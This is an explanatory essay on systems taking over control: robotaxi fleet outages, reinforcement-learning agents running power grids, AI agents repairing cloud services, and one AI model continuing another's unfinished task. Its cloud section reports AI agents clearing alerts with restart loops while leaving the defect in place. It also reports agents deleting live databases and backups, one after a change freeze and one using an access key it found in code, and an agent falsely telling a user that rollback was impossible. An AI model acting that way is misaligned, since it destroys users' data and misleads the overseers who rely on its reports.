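The cars in Wuhan may have stopped because of a shared fault. If a central failure sent every car an instruction to stop, a backup computer in each car would not have helped, because each car would have been correctly following the same bad instruction. An analyst quoted in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* called for more robust backup systems and stronger governance. A useful precaution would be to let a car that loses its central service finish its trip, or drive to the next safe parking place, as long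 as its own sensors are working.

Waymo's order to park and return in waves was a better fallback for the whole fleet than leaving each car to wait for an answer, but it also needs space. Parking 300 cars at six metres each takes 1.8 kilometres of free kerb, which a crowded city centre may not have in an emergency. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads, and they want local officials to help write them. For example, a city could agree in advance which car parks a fleet may use and which streets it must leave clear for fire engines.

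## Power grids: an operator that usually should not act

A driverless car can park and wait for help, but a power grid cannot stop without causing a blackout. When engineers in a control room take over from the previous shift, the switches are already set and the power stations are following a schedule. The new shift can leave both alone for most of the day, but it is hard to recognise the few minutes when doing nothing would black out a town.

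### How one overloaded line causes a blackout

Electricity divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics, so operators cannot send it from a particular power station to a particular town. The division shifts with demand, wind and sunshine. Each line has a thermal limit, the most power it can carry without overheating. A hot line sags towards the ground, so protective equipment disconnects a line that stays over its limit for too long.

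Suppose a town draws 240 megawatts through three identical lines, each carrying 80 megawatts with a limit of 100. If a storm brings one down, the other two immediately carry 120 each, without any action by the operator. If one of those then disconnects, the last has to carry all 240 and fails as well. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same chain of overload, disconnection and redistribution, which engineers call a cascade.

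Operators can break the chain by changing the grid's topology, meaning which parts connect to which. They can switch a line on or off, or split a substation, the junction where lines meet. A substation contains two or more metal bars, and everything attached to the same bar is connected. Moving some lines to a second bar turns one junction into two and pushes power onto other routes. Alternatively, operators can use redispatch, ordering some power stations to produce more and others less. According to a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, topology changes cost almost nothing, while redispatch makes supplying power more expensive.

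Topology changes are cheap, but choosing the right one is hard. A test grid with 14 substations allows about 200 distinct changes, and the larger grids used in competitions allow tens of thousands.

### The do-nothing agent

In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for AI agents. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that advances in five-minute steps. By default, it disconnects a line that stays above its limit for more than three steps in a row, or as soon as the line's loading passes 150% of that limit. The line then stays off for at least ten steps. An agent can change only one substation and one line per step, and the run fails if any customer or generator loses its connection.

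Every agent is scored against a standard "do nothing" agent. In the 2020 competition, an immediate blackout scored −100, surviving as long as the do-nothing agent scored 0, and finishing the scenario scored 80. Agents could earn the last 20 points by cutting operating costs. An agent therefore got a negative score if it blacked out the grid sooner than doing nothing would have.

The do-nothing agent's default is hold, because it leaves the switches where it found them. The simulator continues to balance supply with demand and control the voltage even when the agent does nothing.

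Van der Sar and colleagues tested this agent on four-week scenarios on the 14-substation grid. It survived 20.9% of the time steps on average and finished none of the scenarios. Only 0.185% of the steps it survived had an overloaded line. That is nearly six days of operation with about three overloaded steps, or a quarter of an hour. Doing nothing was harmless for almost all of that time, but doing nothing during those few overloaded steps was enough to lose the grid.

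A "greedy" agent finished every scenario. Whenever a line neared its limit, the agent simulated all the available switching actions and chose the one that resulted in the lowest load on the busiest line. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning survived 87% of the steps, but took 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 370 for the greedy agent.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of actions.

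| Agent | Average survival, out of 28 days |
|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning (DQN) | 7 hours |
| Do nothing | 2.9 days |
| Best earlier learned agent (Rainbow PPO) | 25.7 days |
| Search with a simple survival reward | 27.6 days |

The best agent nearly solved this small benchmark, while the worst did far more harm than doing nothing. The do-nothing agent survived only half as long here as in van der Sar and colleagues' tests on a grid of the same size, so survival times can be compared only within one study.

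Agents do much worse when the simulator includes an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning. In van der Sar and colleagues' version, the do-nothing agent survived 1.9% of the steps and the greedy agent 9.0%, and no agent finished a scenario. They suspect the attacks were too harsh to be a fair test. On the larger grid of the 2022 competition, *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports a median survival of 229 steps (19 hours) for doing nothing and about 1,000 to 1,200 steps (three and a half to four days) for the other agents.

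Holding causes harm partly because routine work goes undone. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, in which agents ran the grid for 24 separate weeks. Baidu's winning agent scored about 60 in the track with attacks. A baseline agent that did nothing except reconnect lines scored about 11, a clear improvement over holding alone.

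In three of that competition's scenarios, the grid was already so overloaded at the start that success appeared impossible, so the agents had probably taken over outside the recoverable set. The organisers suggested filtering out such starts in future, which makes sense for ranking agents. But a real successor may well receive a grid that overloaded, and its aim would then be to save as much of the grid as it can.

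### Calling the policy only when a line is nearly full

One of the winning teams in 2019 added a rule that later competitors adopted. Its learned policy had no say until a line approached its limit. A typical agent now works like this:

1. It reads the loading of every line and finds the highest.
2. If that is below a threshold, often 95%, it leaves the grid alone, apart from housekeeping such as reconnecting lines.
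3. If the loading is above the threshold, the learned policy picks out a few promising actions.
4. The agent simulates each of them one step ahead and carries out the one with the best result.
5. Five minutes later it starts again.

The rule makes training easier because the policy does not have to learn to do nothing. To see how the threshold affects survival, van der Sar and colleagues trained policies with one threshold and tested them with another. The table gives the average share of steps survived on the small grid without attacks.

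| Threshold in training | Tested at 80% | Tested at 90% | Tested at 95% | Tested at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 75% | 79% | 76% |
| 95% | 19% | 67% | 87% | 96% |
| 99% | 18% | 58% | 87% | 97% |

The policy trained at 95% survived five times as long when the agent called it at 99% as at 80%, where it did slightly worse than the do-nothing agent. This may be partly because it had never trained on lightly loaded grids. But the policy trained at 80% also did much better when the agent called it later.

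This is probably because each call is another chance to make a mistake. If one call in 1,000 leads to a fatal action, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 10% chance of causing a blackout, and one that makes 2,000 calls has an 86% chance. A high threshold therefore protects the grid from a mediocre policy. The threshold should matter less for a better policy, and when van der Sar and colleagues combined their best design choices in one agent, it survived 98% of the steps with a 95% threshold and 97% with a 99% threshold.

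Acting early can even help if the agent has a good plan. *HUGO* (2024) describes an agent that starts looking for a better overall grid layout when loading is between 85% and 95%. It changes the layout only if a simulation shows that the new one would reduce loading. On the 2022 competition's test grid, it survived a median of 1,232 steps, compared with 988 for the agent it was built on, which waited until loading reached 95%.

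Many agents also restore the grid's standard layout when loading is low. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks, includes this as a "recovery" rule because operators prefer the starting layout in normal conditions. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests, a similar rule raised survival from 87% to 94%. In simulation, the agent is reversing its own changes, but an agent that takes over in a control room might find a substation split because a repair crew is working nearby. It would need a handover note explaining its predecessor's changes before undoing them.

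### A line at 96% and rising

Suppose one line is at 96% of its limit and its loading rises by two percentage points every five minutes. Under Grid2Op's default rules, this happens if nobody acts:

| Minutes from now | Loading | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | An agent with a 95% threshold would act |
| 5 | 98% | |
| 10 | 100% | An agent with a 99% threshold would act |
| 15 | 102% | First overloaded step |
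| 20 | 104% | |
| 25 | 106% | Last chance to prevent disconnection |
| 30 | 108% | Fourth overloaded step, and the line disconnects |

The agent has 25 minutes, and waiting one step uses five of them. During that step, it can see whether the rise continues and simulate possible responses. Equipment also needs a rest between changes, so an unnecessary action can limit later ones. If a substation can change only once every 15 minutes, using it now makes it unavailable for the next two steps, when the agent may need it for a different problem.

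So the agent should wait if one action would relieve the line. If the remedy requires changing three substations, it has to start by minute 15, since it can change only one per step.

Before waiting, the agent should also simulate the loss of each nearby line, and act immediately if any of those losses would be unrecoverable. If a neighbouring line failed and added 60 percentage points to this line's loading, the loading would jump to 156% and the line would disconnect at once, cutting the time budget from 25 minutes to zero.

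Real operators apply a similar test, known as N-1, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails. The three lines supplying the town would not pass this test at 80% loading, but an agent with a 95% threshold would not act. Present loading is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can leave a grid in a state where a single storm could start a cascade. Auto GCAS can safely wait until the last moment because it can predict an aircraft's path for a few seconds, whereas nobody can predict which line will fail next.

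### Warning a human operator

Even the best agents can fail where a person might not. In one scenario in the 2020 competition, Baidu's agent lost a major line to an attack at 6 a.m. and took 20 actions over the next four hours to keep the grid running. Some of its sequences were too complex for human operators to work out easily. It then failed after another attack that the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled.

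The next competition therefore rewarded agents for warning an operator before failing. These alarms counted for 30% of the total score (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100, whether or not the agent raised alarms |
| Blackout, with an alarm 35 minutes earlier naming the right area | 100 |
| The same alarm naming the wrong area | 67 |
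| Blackout without an alarm in the valid period | −200 |

Alarms were valid from an hour before the blackout to ten minutes before it, and those near either end of that period earned fewer points. The organisers judged that an operator needs about 35 minutes to study the problem and make an informed decision.

A false alarm did not directly lower the agent's score, but it used up part of an "attention budget". The budget held at most three alarms and recovered at a rate of 1.5 a day, so an agent that used all three could not raise another for 16 hours, even if the grid began to fail.

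The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid warning in five of the eight it lost. In the other three, its last alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count. It raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, which is about ten for every blackout. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a blackout were probably reasonable, because the agent may have solved a dangerous problem.

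Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and an expert agent that actively managed the grid. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated possible attacks in advance. With the better rule, the do-nothing agent gave valid warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios and the expert agent in 13. Passive agents are easier to supervise in this respect because an untreated overload usually leads to a blackout, while an active agent may find a way to prevent one.

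No human took part in these tests. After an alarm, the agent kept control until it failed or finished the run. The scores therefore measure whether a warning came in time, but not whether an operator who had been doing something else could have understood the grid and saved it.

### From simulators to control rooms

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. The tool suggests remedies for grid problems, and the human operator keeps full control.

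Changing the topology of real grids already saves money. The electricity market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator in the United States saved nearly $100 million this way in the first part of 2026, according to *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* (Howland, 2026). Federal regulators approved a similar plan for a neighbouring operator in August. This is good evidence that switching works, but it does not show that an AI agent could safely do it alone.

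The simulated agents also have an easier job because they see the complete state of a small grid and the simulator handles voltage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that most demonstrations of AI agents for grid studies use simplified cases, whereas real operators work with large networks, confidential data and strict procedures. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) says that operators must be able to audit an agent's recommendations.

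*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time. While such a tool only advises, its failure need not leave a gap in control, because the operator is still in charge. If it is later allowed to switch lines itself, its designers will have to decide who watches the grid when it stops responding, and how many minutes that person will have to act.

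## Cloud services: an AI agent repairs a system that people are using

Grid operators mostly use AI for advice, but some companies already let AI agents repair the software behind their websites and apps. These repairs are part of site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such services running. When a service fails, an on-call engineer receives a stream of alerts, looks for the cause and changes the live system. An agent that does this job takes control of a service that people are using and that other engineers may have changed minutes earlier.

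The harm from a failing service adds up over time, and there is rarely a point of no return like that of a drifting plasma. Suppose an online shop receives 100 requests a second and a fault makes 20% of them fail. While the agent waits, 1,200 requests fail every minute. If it restarts the wrong program and takes the whole shop down for five minutes, 30,000 requests fail, as many as the fault would cause in 25 minutes.

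Looking before acting is therefore sensible, but requests can keep failing while the agent investigates. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its actions. One night it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm and left the decision to a human engineer. In the shop, about 16,000 requests would fail during an investigation of that length.

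### How far each repair can be undone

| Repair | What it does | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns code or settings to an earlier version | Usually, by installing the newer version again |
| Restart | Stops a program and starts it afresh | No, but often the only loss is unfinished requests and data in memory |
| Failover | Sends users to another copy of the service | Usually, by sending them back, unless the two copies' data now differ |
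| Deletion | Removes something, such as a database or a server | Only if a usable copy exists elsewhere |

Rollback is riskier than it looks because it also removes every other change made since the earlier version. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues explain how Google handles this in *AI in SRE*. They warn that AI is speeding up coding so much that a rollback could remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature where possible.

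The risk of a repair also depends on its timing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that moving users away from a group of servers may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk at a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little room for extra traffic. A restart may erase the program's memory and, with it, evidence of the fault. Even a perfect rollback cannot undo effects outside the system. Vanlightly gives the example in *Remediation* of an email that someone has already read.

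### Benchmarks that break a service on purpose

Researchers test repair agents by running a small working service, sending it artificial traffic, breaking something and letting the agent try to fix it. *RIVA* (2026) describes one such framework, AIOpsLab from Microsoft Research. ITBench is another.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 90 problems with faults such as a wrong network port, buggy code or a damaged disk sector. It can also add brief, unrelated disturbances. A repair counts only if the fault is gone and the service is healthy again, judged partly by whether users' requests succeed. Agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the problems, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were disturbances. All of them tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when it was a harmless disturbance.

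Repair needs a strict definition because an agent can meet a loose one without fixing anything. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, restarting programs in a loop clears the alert but leaves the defect in place.

Agents also often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. They succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. SREGym measures whether and how fast an agent succeeds, but not how many users its failed attempts affect, which is partly why these figures make trial and error look attractive.

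*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures that harm. An agent runs an online shop or a train-booking service for 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive in that time, with around six active at once. Every two minutes, the agent starts afresh with the alert history and its own saved files, and has up to 110 seconds to act. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. A repair counts only if the agent acts on an affected part of the service and the fault clears before then.

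The harm to users is

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)}·q(t) dt,

where e is the share of requests that fail, ℓ is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and q is the number of requests per second. Tian and colleagues divide an agent's D by the D of a run with the same faults in which nobody acts. A result above 100% means that users would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model scored above 100%, and the worst reached 150.5%. None of the seven repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Small differences may be noise, since an agent that apparently never intervened scored 93% with one model and 99% with another, but noise of that size would not explain a score of 150%.

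The benchmark's main score does not include this measure. It gives equal credit for grouping the alerts, finding the cause and making the repair, and is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. A simple rule-based program came second overall, although it left users 11% worse off than if nobody had acted.

One agent failed to repair a fault in time because it tried the wrong fixes first. It identified the broken part, but then made two useless changes to the settings and submitted a patch that the benchmark rejected. It tried the right fix, a rollback, only two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, which was too late for the repair to take effect. Another agent, facing the same type of fault, rolled back about three minutes after it began, and the service recovered.

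These repair rates probably understate what agents can do in ordinary conditions. Tian and colleagues made faults arrive faster than in a typical hour and capped spending at $8 a run. When a run had only five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

Companies report better results from real services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, lists two agents that cut diagnosis time, one by 77% and the other by 26%. The operator of a third agent reported "7.1% agent-induced errors" after more than a year of use. All three figures come from the companies that built the agents. Another survey, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), recommends giving an agent more authority only when tests at that level of authority show that the service recovers and the side effects are acceptable, so a high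 repair rate alone is not enough.

### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system designed to limit the risk that a repair makes things worse. Separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. The detecting and diagnosing agents can read the system's state but not change it.

The rule, which they call "transactional no-regression", needs a measure of how bad things are. They define the severity of a state s as

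μ(s) = w₁·A + w₂·V + w₃·L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Each attempted repair then goes through these steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
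3. It measures severity again. If severity is no higher than at the start, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses all of it.

Between attempts, severity is therefore never higher than when the agent took over. Reading from the system doesn't change it, the agent keeps a repair only if it hasn't raised severity, and undoing a bad repair restores the previous state.

To make undoing possible, STRATUS saves the state of whatever a command is about to change and puts it on a stack. Suppose the agent reduces a checkout program from three copies to none, installs a new version, and starts three copies again. If severity has risen, the undo agent uses the stack to reverse these changes from last to first. Kubernetes, the software that manages many cloud services, makes this easier because engineers describe the state they want and it changes the system to match. STRATUS refuses commands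 that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested what undoing adds, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 1.2 minutes |
| Several attempts without undoing | 3 | 20.4 minutes |
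| Several attempts with undoing | 9 | 13.5 minutes |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between three and nine is large and supports their explanation that failed repairs leave damage that makes the next attempt harder. Their ITBench result is less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems there, but Chen and colleagues found that in eight problems it used the restart trick, which would not work on a lasting fault.

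In SREGym's tests without distractions, STRATUS with a newer model had the highest repair rate, at 78.5%. Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo and retry. Several of them also worked on STRATUS, so a test by an unrelated team would be useful.

### When the system will not go back

The proof assumes that only the agents change the system's severity. In a real outage, severity may also rise or fall by itself while the agent works. For example, it could start at 15 and change during a five-minute repair.

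| Severity after five minutes if nobody acts | Severity after the repair | What the rule requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | Keep the repair | A good repair stays |
| 20 | 17 | Undo the repair | The service loses a repair that was helping |
| 10 | 14 | Keep the repair | A harmful repair stays |

In the middle case, undoing the repair puts the service back on course for a severity of 20 or worse instead of returning it to 15, even if every undo command works. Similarly, in the earlier broom example, moving the hand back to where it was does not straighten the broom.

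A better test would compare the repair with what would have happened without it. Tian and colleagues can do this because they can replay the same faults without an agent. During a live outage, an agent can only forecast what would happen without the repair, and a pessimistic enough forecast would justify almost any repair. If the service runs in many identical copies and the fault affects them all alike, the agent could repair one copy and compare it with the others at the same moment.

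A service can also stay in a bad state after the original cause has gone. Clark and colleagues created this situation in a hotel-booking service by setting its requests to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, sending it 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloading its processors. If every attempt fails, the retries can raise the load to 93,000 attempts a second, which keeps the service overloaded after the processors recover.

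Now suppose an agent takes over just before the collapse and makes a small change that slows the service for a few seconds. Retries pile up and severity jumps. The agent restores the old settings exactly, but the retries continue. The stack holds the settings but not the traffic, so the agent has caused lasting harm that it cannot undo by restoring them. The service may recover if the agent turns most users away for a minute while the backlog clears. Severity would rise at first, but the rule permits that within an attempt if the agent waits for the service to recover before judging the result.

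Users feel these temporary rises even though the rule doesn't count them. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad repair raises severity from 15 to 30 before the agent undoes it, but the official record shows 15 both before and after. Each attempt is limited to 20 commands, but a single command can take minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS cannot perfectly undo everything, particularly changes to an application's own data or to systems outside its control.

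### Agents that deleted live systems

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin. As Vanlightly retells Lemkin's account, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes before the deletion. Afterward, the agent told him that rollback was impossible and the data were gone forever, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

The agent's mistake about rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have given up on recovering the data. Vanlightly describes another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line AI tool, tried to create a folder, failed, and did not notice. It then moved a user's files to the nonexistent folder, destroying them one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in that folder. An undo system should therefore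 record what actually changed rather than rely on the agent's memory.

The second major case happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. A customer system was down for 13 hours after engineers let the AI tool Kiro make changes, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro had run into a problem while working autonomously, so the deletion was apparently an attempted repair.

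Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, which it calls user error, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Decoder reports that Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

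Both accounts can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the tool chose to do it. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, while GeekWire notes that Amazon sells such tools to its customers and so has a particular reason to dispute this story. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but an engineer who knew that customers were using it might have been less likely to choose deletion as a repair. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, which make sense on either account.

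Several cases followed in 2026, though the public evidence about them is thinner:

- In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Tom Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it had found an access key in the company's code and that it deleted the backups too.
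- In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

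Nine seconds is too short for a supervisor to notice a mistake and stop it. Operators have to protect the system beforehand by narrowing the agent's permissions and keeping backups that it cannot reach.

### Why unexplained parts deserve the benefit of the doubt

A successor will often find things it can't explain, such as an idle server, a limit on how many requests a program accepts, or a second copy of a database. It should assume each has a purpose until it has checked. People often call this Chesterton's fence, after the writer G. K. Chesterton, who argued that nobody should remove a fence across a road before finding out why it is there.

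The presumption matters most for safeguards, because they usually look useless. A backup sits unused until something goes wrong, so an agent that searches an hour of logs will find no sign that anyone needs it. STRATUS's severity measure could also miss the harm in deleting an idle backup. The deletion need not trigger an alert, break a service guarantee or make a machine unhealthy, so it could pass the no-regression test. Only the separate ban on commands that cannot be undone would prevent the deletion.

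Checking a repair before making it prolongs the outage for users. Suppose deleting and rebuilding a component would end the outage at once, but has a 5% chance of causing an equally severe outage lasting 13 hours. That risk adds an average of 39 minutes of outage, so a five-minute check that would catch the mistake is well worth making. The same check is worthwhile as long as the chance of causing the 13-hour outage is above about 1 in 156. For a restart that would add one minute to the outage if it were wrong, a 5% risk justifies only three seconds of checking.

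An agent should check carefully before deleting anything, and much less before a restart it knows to be harmless. It can sometimes reduce the harm from a mistake by disconnecting a component instead of deleting it, then watching for problems. This works for parts in daily use but is little help with safeguards such as backups, because a disconnected backup causes no trouble until someone needs it.

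Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents at Google that cannot change the live system directly and must submit each repair to a separate program. The program simulates the repair, checks that no conflicting action is under way, and sends the request to a human if the risk looks high. Agents can already act alone in minor incidents, but critical operations need approval. Approval can be slow at night, and the service keeps failing until someone responds.

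The agent can shorten the outage by choosing a repair that leaves the unexplained part alone. If a healthy copy of the service has room for the extra traffic, the agent can send users there first and then take its time finding out what the part is for.

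## Unfinished tasks: one AI model continues another's work

An AI model can take over a task that another model has half finished, such as a software fix or a customer's order. Users often switch models themselves, moving to a stronger one when a weaker one gets stuck, or to a cheaper one when the hard part seems to be over. A company's software may also switch models mid-conversation because of an upgrade or because the usual model is unavailable.

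### What the successor inherits

Suppose a company asks a model to send a supplier a summary of the company's security controls by Friday, and a second model takes over on Thursday. The second model finds a finished draft in a folder. The first model has promised the supplier that the summary will arrive by 5 p.m., but the company's security team has not yet approved sharing it.

The draft is still there after the switch, but the promise and the missing approval may be mentioned only in the record of the first model's work. That record can reach the successor as a full transcript, as a summary, or not at all. A successor that sees only the draft could reasonably conclude that it only needs to send it.

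In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a successor repeats when it receives the files without the record. They interrupted a Qwen model on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check each fix. They froze the files at 181 points, such as just after the first edit or the first test result, and had three successors continue from each. The table gives the share of tasks solved, followed by the median number of actions and results in the successor's log.

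| Received with the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Full transcript | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

Every form of record saved effort for all three successors. The effect on how many tasks they solved is less certain, and the gains that Qwen and Gemma made from summaries and notes could be due to chance. The solved rates also make takeovers look easier than they are. At 61 of the 181 points, the files already contained a working fix, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where the fix was incomplete, successors with the files alone solved 14% to 24% of the tasks. The best form of record raised this to between 24% and 28%.

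Successors without a record needed the most steps when the predecessor had already edited the code in response to a failed test. The files did not show what the predecessor had tested or why it had made the edit.

### How another model's record changes the successor's answers

A record can also change how well the successor performs. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model conduct a conversation up to the last reply, which a second model wrote. They compared that reply with the one the second model gave after conducting the whole conversation itself. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models.

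In one test, the user added new instructions at each turn, and switching models changed how often the last reply followed all of them. The largest gain was 13 percentage points, for GPT-5-nano, a small model, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun the conversation. The largest drop was almost 8 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 after GPT-5-nano had begun it. The effect was statistically significant at the 95% level for 18 pairs of models, when chance alone would produce about four.

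In the other test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout. Switching models still raised or lowered some scores by about four points. Khraishi and colleagues think successors sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. If so, an inherited mistake can persist even when the successor has the information to correct it.

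A simple sum predicts much of the effect:

change in score ≈ average change + predecessor's influence + successor's sensitivity.

This accounted for 70% of the variation between pairs in the passage test and 74% in the instruction test. A predecessor's influence was fairly similar in the two tests, but a successor's sensitivity differed between them, so a company would need to test a successor on the kind of work it will inherit.

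### Handing over to a stronger or a weaker model

Users who switch to a stronger model presumably expect it to rescue the task. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58,000 coding runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and switched models in both directions at seven different points.

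The successor always received the edited files. Depending on the condition, it also had the full transcript, a summary by the predecessor, a summary it wrote itself after reading the transcript, or nothing more. The table shows the results when the stronger model took over, along with the average cost per task.

| Weaker model hands over to stronger | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
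| Full transcript | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Summary by the weaker model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 |
| Summary by the stronger model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Throw everything away and restart | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

In both families, the stronger model lost more than half of its advantage over the weaker one when it was given the full transcript. For Claude, using the full transcript was also the most expensive option. Restarting solved ten percentage points more of the tasks and cost 44% less, including the cost of the abandoned work. Each of the stronger Claude model's steps cost about 2.2 times as much with the transcript as with the weaker model's summary.

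The choice is less clear for GPT. Continuing from the full transcript cost about $0.53 per solved task, compared with $0.61 for restarting, but it left about twice as many tasks unsolved.

In both families, the stronger model did better without the transcript, but it still scored lower than after a restart, by about seven points for Claude and four for GPT. Without the transcript, it received only the edited files and a line explaining that another agent had worked on them, so the weaker model's edits are the most likely cause of the remaining loss.

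When the stronger model handed over to the weaker one, dropping the transcript did harm.

| Stronger model hands over to weaker | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Summary by the weaker model | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Summary by the stronger model | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Full transcript | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

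The figures for each model working alone differ between the two tables because each table counts only tasks that were still unfinished at the switch. Without any record, the weaker Claude model took 1.6 times as many steps as with the stronger model's summary, and the weaker GPT model took twice as many. They probably used the extra steps to find information the stronger models had already found.

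A transcript from a stronger model may contain a diagnosis that the model taking over could not have reached, and one from a weaker model may contain mistakes that it would have avoided. KC and Budathoki's results fit this explanation, since Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from the full transcript.

Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once in each arrangement, so small differences between the rows may be noise. The reversal between the two directions is more convincing because it appeared in both families, but it may not extend far beyond coding. On questions requiring a long web search, the stronger GPT model kept about 96% of its advantage when it inherited the weaker one's transcript, although restarting was still cheaper. A list of pages already searched is useful whoever searched them, whereas a wrong theory about a bug can mislead the next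 model.

### Structured notes or the latest part of the transcript

A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. The simplest remedy is to give the successor only the most recent part of the transcript, but this omits whatever the predecessor settled early on. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recent transcripts with structured notes of the same length, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. It tested six successors on HSC-Bench, a benchmark of 1,039 tasks.

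In 300 of the tasks, the successor had to find the code relevant to a software problem. All six did better with structured notes. The notes kept 93% of the relevant file locations the predecessor had come across, while the recent transcripts kept 13%.

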